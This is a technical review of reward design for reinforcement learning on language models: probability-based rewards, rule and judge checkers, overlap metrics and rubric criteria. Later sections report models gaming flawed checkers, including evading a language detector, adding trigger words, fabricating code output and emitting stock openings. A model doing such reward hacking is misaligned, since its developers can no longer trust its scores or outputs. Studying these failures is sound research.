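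RLPR also measures $r'$, the mean probability of the reference without any reasoning. The reward is $r - r'$, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, where $r$ is the mean probability with reasoning. Subtracting $r'$ alone would not change GRPO's advantages, since $r'$ is the same for every sample from a prompt. Clipping at 0 does change them, because all samples whose reasoning lowers the mean probability get the same reward of 0. RLPR also drops prompts whose samples get nearly equal rewards.

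To test this reward, Yu and colleagues had people label sampled responses as correct or incorrect, with eight responses to each of 50 general and 50 mathematical prompts. They then computed the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen incorrect one to the same prompt, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. On the general prompts, rules reached 0.61, Ma and colleagues' judge 0.69, and RLPR's reward about 0.90. Even a scoring model with half a billion parameters beat the judge. The reward had almost no correlation with response length (−0.06 on average), so it wasn't just favoring long answers.

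For a yes-or-no reward, the AUC equals $(1 + J)/2$, where $J$ is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. The two lower AUCs therefore correspond to $J$ values of about 0.22 and 0.38. Part of RLPR's lead comes from its graded scores, which seldom tie, and this is also an advantage in GRPO. However, 50 prompts are a small sample.

The training experiments used 77,000 non-mathematics prompts from Ma and colleagues' collection. The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-7B over four general benchmarks alone and over those four plus three mathematics tests.

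| Training | General | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| VeriFree | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| Rules | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| Ma and colleagues' model, trained with a judge | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| RLPR | 56.1 | 53.6 |

RLPR scored highest, but it beat rule-based rewards by only 1.4 points on the general benchmarks, a small gain given the large difference in AUC. On Llama-3.1-8B, it led them by about four points. Yu and colleagues obtained VeriFree's low score by running its code themselves, and Gupta and Joshi caution that the same method scores differently in papers that use different graders.

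Averaging made the largest difference. Replacing the mean with the product lowered the score on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, from 55.4 to 33.5, below the untrained model's 41.4. Removing the no-reasoning baseline lowered the score on the same test by 2.7 points.

### Predicting a story's next chapter

A chapter of a novel has thousands of tokens and no correct version. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained a policy to plan the next chapter of a book. They used 30 books published in 2024 or later to reduce the chance that the models had already seen them. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, received an outline of the book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasoned about these and wrote a detailed plan. The reward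 depended on how much the plan helped a frozen copy of the starting model predict the real chapter.

The measure was perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so lower is better. For chapter $c$, story information $x$ and plan $p$, the percentage improvement is

$$I = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(c \mid x, p)}{\text{PPL}(c \mid x)}\right).$$

The reward was 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for one from 0.05% to just under 1%, 0.9 for one from 1% to just under 2%, and 1 for one of 2% or more. For example, a plan that lowered the perplexity from 20 to 19.7, a 1.5% improvement, would earn a reward of 0.9. The thresholds are low because plans help little in predicting the exact words of a chapter. Before training, the average plan made the prediction 0.06% worse.

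After training, the frozen model wrote new chapters from the policy's plans, and people who worked in creative writing compared them with alternatives. Their estimated chance of preferring the trained policy's chapters was 76.5% against chapters written without a plan, 64.7% against chapters from an untrained policy's plans, and 90.0% against chapters from a model fine-tuned on the real chapters. The fine-tuned model was a weak baseline, since it had only 1,004 chapters to learn from and often repeated itself. Each comparison used only 20 pairs of chapters, so the 64.7% result could easily be due to chance.

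Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity correlated at 0.33 with people's preferences. The reward therefore partly reflects quality, but most of what readers liked had little to do with predicting the author's text. The synopsis probably helped, because it gave the policy a rough outline of what happens next. Without it, a good plan for a different plot would have received no reward.

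### Likelihood rewards on long answers

A broader comparison suggests that such rewards often fail to teach reasoning when answers are long. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models, one Llama and one Qwen, on two sets of mathematics questions with short answers and two sets of questions with long answers.

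On the short answers, all the rewards did about equally well when the model always chose its most likely token. For Qwen on the MATH competition problems, accuracy rose from 21.2% to between 55.9% and 57.4%. When the model sampled its answers instead, accuracy was 55.4% with exact match, 53.3% with the product, 47.3% with the mean and 44.2% with the logarithm. The logarithm severely penalizes a model for giving the reference almost no probability, so the model learns to spread probability over several plausible answers, and random sampling picks wrong ones more often.

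The next table shows the results for Llama on about 50,000 mathematical proofs and about 50,000 general instructions. Perplexity is measured on held-out references, and the reasoning length includes a few formatting tokens.

| Training | Perplexity, proofs | Reasoning tokens, proofs | Perplexity, instructions | Reasoning tokens, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
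| Product | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Mean | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
| Logarithm | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| SFT, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

Rewarding the product of the token probabilities taught the model nothing about proofs, as expected from such tiny values. Rewarding the mean or the logarithm lowered the perplexity to about the level of SFT, but the models almost stopped reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with a lower log-probability of the reference even before training, which is a likely cause because it means training favored short reasoning from the beginning. On short mathematical answers, the reasoning also shrank but then grew longer again, presumably because the model needed it to find the result.

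They tried a stronger KL penalty and a penalty for short reasoning. Both preserved the reasoning but made the predictions worse. They also tried first training the model to write the references after its own reasoning. This kept the reasoning stable, but the model only matched SFT. Much longer training might change the result, since an earlier study that trained about ten times as long eventually beat SFT on long answers with a related reward.

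Perplexity on the references is a narrow test, however. A model that learned to write better proofs in its own words could score worse on it, and the long-answer experiments had no separate measure of quality. Jiang and colleagues did grade open-ended answers, and found that training with a probability reward worked nearly as well as training with a reward model. Wang and colleagues also report that their method beat SFT after training on 200,000 general question-and-answer pairs. It gives more weight to tokens that are hard to predict without reasoning, and rewards reasoning only when it does better than no reasoning.

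The last condition may explain some of the disagreement. In Gurung and Lapata's method, too, a plan that doesn't help earns nothing. The model that predicts the chapter is frozen, so the policy can't improve its reward by dropping the plan and learning to predict the chapter directly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' models were free to do the equivalent and did so. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has isolated the difference.

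### Correct answers in other words

When more than one answer is correct, the reward can be higher for worse reasoning. Suppose the reference is "8/5". After one piece of reasoning, the policy would write "8/5" with probability 0.5, "1.6" with probability 0.4 and a wrong answer otherwise. After another, it would write "8/5" with probability 0.6 and a wrong answer otherwise. The first leads to a correct answer 90% of the time but gets a reward of 0.5, while the second leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and gets 0.6. Gupta and Joshi describe VeriFree as exchanging the false positives of a judge for the false negatives of exact matching. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes both VeriFree and RLPR as unsuitable for creative writing and subjective questions for this reason.

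Averaging over tokens reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a reference begins "Water expands as it", the next word, "freezes", is likely whatever the reasoning was, so a policy that would have explained the matter differently still gets some credit. But such easily guessed tokens provide little evidence about whether the reasoning was right. The policy can also raise its reward by rehearsing phrases that the reference is likely to contain, and the reward doesn't distinguish this from working out the answer.

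Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, try to reward answers worded differently from the reference. They add a bonus to RLPR's mean when the policy's own answer has a lower mean probability than the reference and the gap is below a limit. The limit grows with the probability of the reference, on the theory that a policy confident of the reference has probably also answered correctly. They had a language model reword the references and checked 2,000 of the rewordings by hand. The policy trained with the bonus gave these rewordings a higher probability than one trained with RLPR did.

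The evidence that answers improved is mixed. Scores on writing tasks were 3.35 points higher than with RLPR. On six reasoning benchmarks, the average for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 50.0 to 51.3, but nearly all of the gain came from the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 questions. The average for Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 38.1 to 38.2. The bonus is given without checking correctness, so a wrong answer also earns it if its probability falls within the limit.

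## How correct answers that differ from the reference lose reward

Every reward described so far gives low scores to some correct answers because their wording or content differs from the reference. GRPO then trains the policy away from many of these answers.

### One group of eight answers

Suppose the policy samples eight answers to a question and four of them are correct. A perfect yes-or-no reward gives one to each correct answer and zero to the rest. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every correct answer has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. Now suppose the reward gives zero to two of the correct answers because of their wording. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43.

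| Answers | Advantage, perfect reward | Advantage, faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, accepted | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2 correct, rejected | +1 | −0.58 |
| 4 wrong | −1 | −0.58 |

The update now penalizes the two rejected answers as much as the wrong ones. Compared with before, it reinforces the two accepted answers more and penalizes the wrong answers less. If the reward had rejected all four correct answers, the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

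The four correct answers still average +0.58, so training favors correct answers overall. If the rejections are random, each correct wording sometimes gets +1.73 and sometimes −0.58, and all of them become more likely in the long run. But a wording that is always rejected disappears along with the wrong answers.

In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues measured how common such rejections are in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, graded the answers. The researchers kept the 226,000 rejected answers that gave a final result in the required box and had two other language models regrade them. Both models accepted 87,000 (38.5%), which the researchers counted as correct. They then checked 200 of these by hand and found one grading mistake.

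The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of the correct ones. If the checker accepted most of the other 770,000 or so answers, it rejected only a little over 10% of the correct ones. But training tends to use hard questions, on which rejections matter more. When the researchers trained two Qwen models on 5,000 such questions, about 20% of all sampled answers were correct but rejected. Early in training, Prime Verifier accepted no answers to about 50% of the prompts, while the regrading accepted none for only 35%. So the policy had answered another 15% of the prompts correctly at least once, but it learned nothing from them because all the rewards were zero.

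### Losing a wording and losing an idea

An overall error rate doesn't show whether correct answers are rejected at random. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) argues that such a rate might show that 6% of correct answers are rejected, but not which kinds of answer they are.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a checker consistently rejects certain kinds of correct answers. The task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, so the right answer was always known. In one experiment, the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common code for displaying a formula. The models first stopped using the code and then improved at arithmetic, reaching about the same accuracy as with a perfect checker. In a more extreme experiment, the checker rejected all correct answers in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while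 an OLMo model inserted repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misidentify the language of its answers.

These false negatives delayed learning but did little lasting harm to accuracy, because a sum has the same result in any format or language. The policy could keep the result and change only how it wrote it. That isn't always possible with explanations. In the example about ice, the lattice answer shares few words with the reference because it gives a different explanation. A policy that learns to avoid this answer loses the explanation as well as the wording. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a reward rejects everything in some domain, the policy can't improve there at all.

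### The answer closest to all the others

Graded rewards such as BLEU or embedding similarity seldom reject an answer outright, but they also favor some correct answers over others. Experts asked the same question would write different answers, and the stored reference is only one of them. Let $p(y^* \mid x)$ be the probability that an expert answers question $x$ with $y^*$, and let $s(y, y^*)$ be the similarity of a sampled answer $y$ to that reference. The expected score of $y$ is

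$$U(y) = \sum_{y^*} p(y^* \mid x)\, s(y, y^*).$$

The policy's average reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, U(y)$, is a weighted average of the expected scores $U(y)$, so it can't be higher than the largest of them. The policy reaches that maximum by always giving the answer with the highest $U$, called the consensus answer. This is the best it can do over many prompts, because it can't predict which expert wrote the reference for a new question. With a single prompt, it could do better by memorizing the stored reference.

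Suppose 40% of town planners would reopen an abandoned railway line for trains (A), 30% would turn it into a cycle path (B) and 30% would turn it into a footpath (C). No planner would write answer D, "The line should be put to good use for the whole community." The similarities in this example are invented.

| Answer | Reference A (40%) | Reference B (30%) | Reference C (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
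| A: trains | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| B: cycle path | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| C: footpath | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.62 |
| D: good use | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The bland answer gets the highest reward, and the planners' most common suggestion gets the lowest. A policy that gave A, B and C as often as the planners do would average 0.58, less than if it always gave the bland answer, so the reward penalizes it for being as varied as they are.

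Translation systems sometimes look for the consensus answer on purpose, by generating many translations and choosing the one most similar to the rest. *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) discusses an interpretation of this method as a weighted vote. In such a vote, a minority view can win only if its wording resembles the majority's. In the railway example, each planner who favors B also gives 0.8 of a vote to C, and vice versa, but A gets only 0.2 of a vote from each planner who favors another suggestion. If that stays the same, more than 56% of planners would have to favor A before it beat D.

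The calculation assumes that training maximizes the average score, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can change which answer training favors. Suppose the policy nearly always writes D, and a group contains seven Ds and one B. When the reference is B or C, the B scores higher than the Ds and has an advantage of +2.65. When the reference is A, it scores lower and has an advantage of −2.65. Because the size of the score difference no longer matters and B scores higher 60% of the time, GRPO would tend to move the policy from D to B or C. A single A in a group of Ds, Bs or Cs would score higher only 40% of the time, so A loses with or without the division.

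A KL penalty can preserve some variety. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the policy that maximizes average score minus the penalty gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\, e^{U(y)/\beta}$. If the starting model writes the four answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, A's share falls from 25% to 10% and D's rises to 36%. If $\beta$ is 0.01, D's share rises to 91%.

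The consensus answer can be at least as good as an expert's. If the experts all state the same fact and each makes a different small slip, the answer closest to all of them will probably contain none of the slips. The policy can also keep any variety that is predictable from the prompt, for example by suggesting trains when the question asks for a public transport plan. The problem arises when good answers differ in ways that can't be predicted from the prompt. Creative writing is an extreme case, because two good poems about the sea may share little beyond the phrases that most such poems contain.

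### What happened to variety in image captions

The clearest measurements of lost variety come from image captioning, where researchers rewarded models for similarity to human captions years before GRPO. The standard dataset has at least five human captions per image. The usual reward, CIDEr, counts the sequences of one to four words that the model's caption shares with the human captions, gives more weight to rare sequences, and averages the result over the human captions.

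In *Describing like Humans*, Wang and Chan (2019) sampled ten captions for each of 5,000 images from a range of models. Two of the models had the same design, but one was trained only with cross-entropy loss, the objective used in SFT, while the other was then trained on CIDEr as well. The first model's captions for an image were nearly always completely different from one another, while the second's were almost always the same. Training on CIDEr also drastically reduced the model's vocabulary. Wang and Chan conclude that the reward encourages common words and phrases, as the consensus argument predicts.

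Variety alone is not a good goal, because many of the first model's captions were inaccurate. Training on a mixture of cross-entropy loss and CIDEr produced captions closer to human ones in both accuracy and diversity. Giving CIDEr more weight made the captions more accurate but less varied.

*Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning* (Luo and Shakhnarovich, 2020) tested whether a model trained on CIDEr can still produce the other captions if sampling is more random. The study varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and tried several other ways of generating captions. A higher temperature made the captions more varied, but in every setting the CIDEr-trained model had a worse combination of diversity and accuracy than the model trained only with cross-entropy loss.

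These were small models writing single sentences, and results for modern language models are less worrying. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with the keyword and style reward of Jiang and colleagues, its answers were about as varied as when it was trained with a reward model. They were also nearly as varied as answers from the developer's instruction-trained version. Their Self-BLEU (the average BLEU between an answer and the others to the same prompt) was 24.0, compared with 23.7 for the developer's version. One likely reason is that the keywords cover only a small part of the reference, so the policy can vary the rest without losing content reward.

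However, Self-BLEU is a weak test of whether ideas have disappeared. In an example from Wang and Chan, a measure of this kind gives the captions "zebras grazing grass", "grazing grass" and "zebras grazing" the same score as three copies of "zebras grazing". The comparison also lacks a human baseline, so all three models' outputs could be much less varied than people's. Chang and colleagues' creative-writing scores don't measure variety.

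### Checking rejected answers again

One remedy is to have a model recheck rejected answers. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to recognize correct answers that Prime Verifier had rejected. They used 159,000 training examples, half correct and half wrong, including synthetic ones in which a larger model had rewritten answers in equivalent forms. During reinforcement learning, TinyV checks only the answers that the rule-based verifier rejects, which adds about 6% to the training time.

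The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions known to cause false negatives, once with the rules alone and once with the second check. The table shows accuracy.

| Test | Rules | Rules and second check |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 |
| MATH | 72.40 | 73.40 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.65 | 32.40 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 |

Nearly all of the average gain of 2.64 points comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions chosen because their answers are hard to verify. On the other three tests, the gain averages less than 0.2 points. (The drop on AMC is probably a single question, since the percentages fit a test of 83 questions.) The difference is partly due to grading, because a language model graded HardVerify-Math while Prime Verifier graded the other tests. If a policy had learned to write correct answers in forms that Prime Verifier's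 rules reject, it would get no credit for them on those tests. So the second check may have helped more than those three scores suggest, though it's unclear from these results how much.

Leaving out questions with hard-to-verify answers gave worse results. Training on 5,000 questions with simple answers, using only the rules, produced an average score of 49.18, including 53.01 on HardVerify-Math.

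A second check of this kind can only add acceptances, so it can't correct false positives and may create new ones. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. They also describe a method that rechecks only about 10% of rejections, uses the results to estimate the false negative rate, and adjusts the updates to compensate. In an experiment that introduced format-dependent false negatives, the method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2, but with real checkers the gain was between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

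Both methods work for answers that are equivalent to the reference but written differently. A second check that compares the answer suggesting trains with a reference suggesting a cycle path should still reject the answer, because the two suggestions differ in substance.

### Several references

A reward can credit different ideas only if it allows for more than one good answer. Whether collecting several references achieves this depends on how the reward combines them. Averaging the similarity over all the references makes each score less noisy but doesn't change the expected scores, so D still scores highest on average. The same problem occurred in image captioning, where CIDEr averages over at least five human captions and the models still lost their variety.

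If the reward is instead the similarity to the closest reference, a different answer scores highest. The next table gives the expected scores in the railway example, assuming the references come from independently chosen planners.

| Answer | 1 reference | 2 references | 3 references | 5 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: trains | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| B or C: a path | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
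| D: good use | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With only two references, all three real suggestions score higher than the bland one. With five, A no longer scores much below B and C. Rewarding rarer views takes many more references, because most sets of five don't include an answer that only one planner in twenty would give.

The measured benefits of extra references are much smaller than this example suggests. Jiang and colleagues averaged 31.1 with the best of three references for each key point and 30.7 with a single reference. Chang and colleagues got no benefit from five references when training on BLEU. But neither experiment tested the case where extra references should help most. Jiang and colleagues used one language model to write their references, which probably differed less than several experts' answers would, and the benchmarks didn't reward unusual answers.

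With best matching, an answer needs to resemble only one reference, so a single poor reference can earn it a high score. Averaging reduces this risk. Choosing the best match separately for each key point can also reward an answer that combines incompatible parts of different references, such as a new station from one plan and a cycle path on the same track from another.

### Criteria drawn from the reference

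A judge can also apply a checklist drawn from the reference, so that an answer can meet the criteria with different wording. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) scores sampled answers on yes-or-no criteria generated from a synthesized reference, and argues that such criteria help reward content rather than style.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the HealthBench comparison mentioned earlier, in which criteria written without a reference produced a worse policy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 medical conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o-mini then read the criteria and gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10. In two simpler methods, GPT-4o-mini rated answers without criteria. It saw the reference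 in one method but not in the other.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Rating without reference or criteria | 23.9 |
| Rating against the reference | 31.7 |
| Criteria written without the reference | 32.0 |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8 |
| Criteria written from the reference | 35.9 |

Giving o3-mini the reference when it wrote criteria raised the score by 3.9 points, and grading with those criteria scored 4.2 points higher than having the judge compare answers with the reference directly. Both figures need some caution. HealthBench grades answers with criteria written by physicians, which may favor policies trained on criteria. When GPT-4o wrote the criteria without a reference, the score was 34.2, only 1.7 points below the best result, so a stronger model could make up for much of the missing reference.

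A later experiment found the opposite ranking on the same benchmark. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 100,000 questions from ten fields with four different rewards, keeping the data and algorithm the same. The table shows three of the seven benchmarks and the average of all seven.

| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
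| Judge alone | 44.4 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 49.5 |
| Same general criteria for every question | 46.0 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Similarity to the reference, rated by a judge | 50.1 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 |
| Criteria for each question | 41.5 | 38.2 | 54.9 | 52.7 |

Rewarding similarity to the reference gave the best medical answers but the lowest average score, while rewarding answers for meeting criteria specific to each question gave the worst medical answers but the highest average. Nearly all of the difference in the average comes from IFEval, the automatic test of instruction-following. Without it, the two rewards average 52.2 and 52.3. Li and colleagues explain that a good medical answer has to contain particular facts and warnings, which a strong reference is likely to include, while an answer to an IFEval prompt succeeds by following the instructions, whether or not it resembles a particular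 text. The similarity reward also came last on WritingBench, as expected from the consensus argument, but by only about two points.

Criteria can also include the reference's arbitrary choices. In one training example from Gunjal and colleagues, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), then recommends starting with about 150 for safety. One of the resulting criteria, marked essential, is a recommendation of "about 150 mEq". An answer with the same calculation and warning but a different cautious dose would fail that criterion. It would still earn 17 of the 22 points for desirable content under the example's weights, while a strict equivalence judge might give it zero.

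The loss is larger when a good answer takes an entirely different approach from the reference. Criteria written from the cycle-path plan would probably cover surfacing, lighting and safe crossings, and a plan to reopen the line for trains would fail most of them.

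## How models learn to imitate the surface of the reference

A matching reward can also favor answers that share the reference's form but not its content. If the references tend to begin with a heading, a sampled answer with a heading may score slightly higher than one without, regardless of their quality. Over many training steps, this small advantage can change how the policy writes.

### When a feature spreads

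Suppose a training step multiplies the probability of every answer $y$ by $1 + \eta\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, where $r(y)$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward and $\eta$ is a small step size. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if the answer has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. The share of answers with the feature, $f$, then changes by

$$\Delta f = \eta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)\, s(y) = \eta \,\text{Cov}(r, s) = \eta\, f(1-f)\, d,$$

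where $d$ is the average reward of answers with the feature minus that of answers without it. If 10% of answers have a heading like the reference's and these score 0.1 higher on average, the rate is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. With $\eta = 1$, the share rises from 10% to 10.9% in one step.

A feature spreads fastest when half the answers have it. A heading that starts in one answer in a thousand takes about 50 such steps to reach 10%, then about 22 more to reach 50%. A feature can't spread if the policy never produces it.

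Real training steps don't follow this formula exactly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and reinforcing one answer also changes the probabilities of others because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a version that holds for any update by replacing the reward with the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. The result is the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how a trait's average changes between generations. This ratio is known only after the update, so the exact version can explain a trait's growth but can't forecast it.

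Training can make a feature more common even if the feature doesn't improve the answer or affect the reward. In a simulation, Soubki and colleagues gave each of 8,192 possible answers a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward. They then assigned a feature that was more common among the better answers, and GRPO made it more common overall. When they assigned the feature mostly to worse answers, it became rarer.

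They found a similar effect when they trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, five of nine runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. The other four did not, so a positive covariance between following hints and reward doesn't guarantee that outcome. Perhaps those models learned the arithmetic early, after which following the hint no longer raised the reward. When the hints were right 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four options, the models ended up ignoring them.

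The covariance also depends on how many prompts the feature helps with. An opening phrase that adds 0.02 to the score on each of 5,000 prompts has an average effect of 0.02, while a fact that adds 0.5 on only one of them has an average effect of 0.0001. The covariance rule therefore suggests that more varied training favors surface features that help on many prompts. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) similarly predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favors strategies that work across many environments.

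### Features that can raise the score

Most lexical rewards, including BLEU, favor answers close to the reference in length. But adding words to an answer never lowers its recall, so a reward based only on recall encourages long answers. This happened when Jiang and colleagues rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the answer. A probability reward does not directly favor any length for the sampled answer, because it scores the reference instead.

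However, a policy may not easily learn to produce answers of a particular length. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer within a range of lengths, right or wrong. In most runs, the checker accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout training. The share rose to about 50% for some of the wider ranges, and was consistently higher for ranges near 300 tokens, about the length answers reached with a perfect checker.

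Layout can raise lexical scores because BLEU counts the symbols for headings and bullet points like any other tokens. Learned metrics can also give higher scores to layouts that the raters liked, and headings and lists became much more common during training with PrefBERT. An equivalence judge that receives only the final line can't reward the layout of the rest of the answer, but the program that extracts that line may require a certain format. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to add a box at the end of their answers to satisfy Math-Verify.

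It is harder to show that a policy copied its layout from the references. Chang and colleagues found more headings, lists and similar formatting in answers from BLEU-trained models than in those from SFT models. But the models trained with a reward model, which scores answers without a reference, used the most formatting.

Stock phrases are especially valuable under BLEU. Suppose an answer of 100 words shares 40 words, 15 word pairs, 5 triples and 2 four-word sequences with a reference of the same length, which gives it a BLEU of about 0.089. If a four-word phrase such as "it is important to" replaces four unmatched words and occurs in the reference, the score rises 29%, to about 0.115. Replacing one unmatched word with a correct date would raise the original score by only 0.6% if the words around it still didn't match. If the phrase is common in the references, a policy can learn to use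 it on every prompt, but it has to work out the date each time.

Judges can favor stock phrases unrelated to the reference. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge tended to accept generic openings to a chain of reasoning. By the end of the run, 94.26% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:".

A reward can also favor the right terms without the argument that connects them. The list "water, freezing, expansion, lower density" doesn't explain why ice floats, but it would earn credit for keywords and probably a fairly high embedding similarity. BLEU would score it very low because almost none of its word sequences would match the reference. Gupta and Joshi report a related problem on a logic benchmark where models had to find the general rule behind a set of examples. The checker tested only the labels the rule was supposed to produce, and on up to 74% of the hard tasks, one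 model listed labels instead of giving a rule.

Finally, a policy can list several possible answers to raise the chance that one matches the reference. Suppose a policy gives equal probability to 1648 and 1658 as the date of a treaty. A rule that accepts any answer containing the reference "1648" gives "1648 or 1658" the full reward, while guessing a single year earns half of it on average. A judge that reads the whole answer could also accept "1648 or 1658", unless its instructions require one final answer. BLEU discourages this kind of hedging. If the reference is "The treaty was signed in 1648 and ended the war", the same sentence with "1648 or 1658" scores 0.63, which is less than the 0.66 for the wrong year alone. These examples show what the rewards encourage, but there are few measurements of how often policies learn to hedge in this way.

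### Summaries trained on ROUGE

An early warning came from summarization research in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017), which trained a network on about 287,000 news articles with short reference summaries. For each article, the network sampled one summary and produced another by always choosing the most likely next word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE score and less likely otherwise. ROUGE-1 counts words shared with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs. The table compares this reinforcement learning method with supervised training and with a mixture of the two.

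| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 |
| ROUGE as the reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest scores on two of the three measures, but people found its summaries the least readable. The mixed objective restored readability and kept part of the gain in ROUGE. Its supervised half rewards a summary for being probable text, which ROUGE doesn't measure. On these articles, training on ROUGE alone raised the score for matching word pairs much less than the score for ROUGE-L, which allows gaps between the matching words. This suggests that the network learned to include the right words without always connecting them well. On a second set of articles, however, the word-pair score improved about as much as the others.

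*Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only model's scores out of its comparison because that model's summaries were hard to read. Its own system used reinforcement learning to choose sentences from the article, and a separate component rewrote them. In a test on 100 articles, people rated the system's summaries more readable and more relevant than an earlier system's.

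ROUGE was a poor reward partly because reinforcement learning depends on scores for individual answers, where ROUGE is unreliable. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) notes that ROUGE ranks whole systems reliably when its scores are averaged over many summaries. On 2,500 individual summaries, though, ROUGE could hardly identify the ones that people liked. Summarizers trained with a reward learned from human ratings received significantly higher ratings than the best earlier systems.

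*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured how summary quality changes as selection for ROUGE becomes stronger. A model generated several summaries of each text, and the researchers kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, so sampling more summaries meant stronger selection. They did not train a model on ROUGE. Quality peaked earlier with ROUGE than with reward models trained on human choices, and at a substantially lower level. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched human preferences on about 57% of pairs from supervised models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on pairs from a model trained on human feedback. The reward models still matched human preferences on 62% of the pairs from that model.

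Training on lexical overlap now seems less likely to make text unreadable. People rated Qwen2.5-3B's answers slightly higher after training on ROUGE-L than before, though GPT-4 rated them lower. As with BLEU, this is probably because the starting model is stronger. Paulus and colleagues' network had learned to write only from news summaries, so it was probably more likely to sample broken sentences that ROUGE would reward. But even with a stronger starting model, ROUGE becomes less informative as answers improve.

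### Checkers with a planted flaw

In real training, it is hard to separate the effect of a surface feature from everything else that changes. Egashira and colleagues avoided this problem by planting flaws in an otherwise perfect checker for their arithmetic task. Some of their checkers accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The table shows the share of 500 new questions that the trained models answered correctly.

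| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered performance by a few points, but the policies learned to exploit the words "Certainly" and "python". The outcomes differed because the policies also learned the behavior that usually accompanies each word. Answers that began with "Certainly" still solved the problem in the usual way, but accuracy stopped improving because nearly every answer already earned the full reward. With "python", the models wrote some code and then made up its output.

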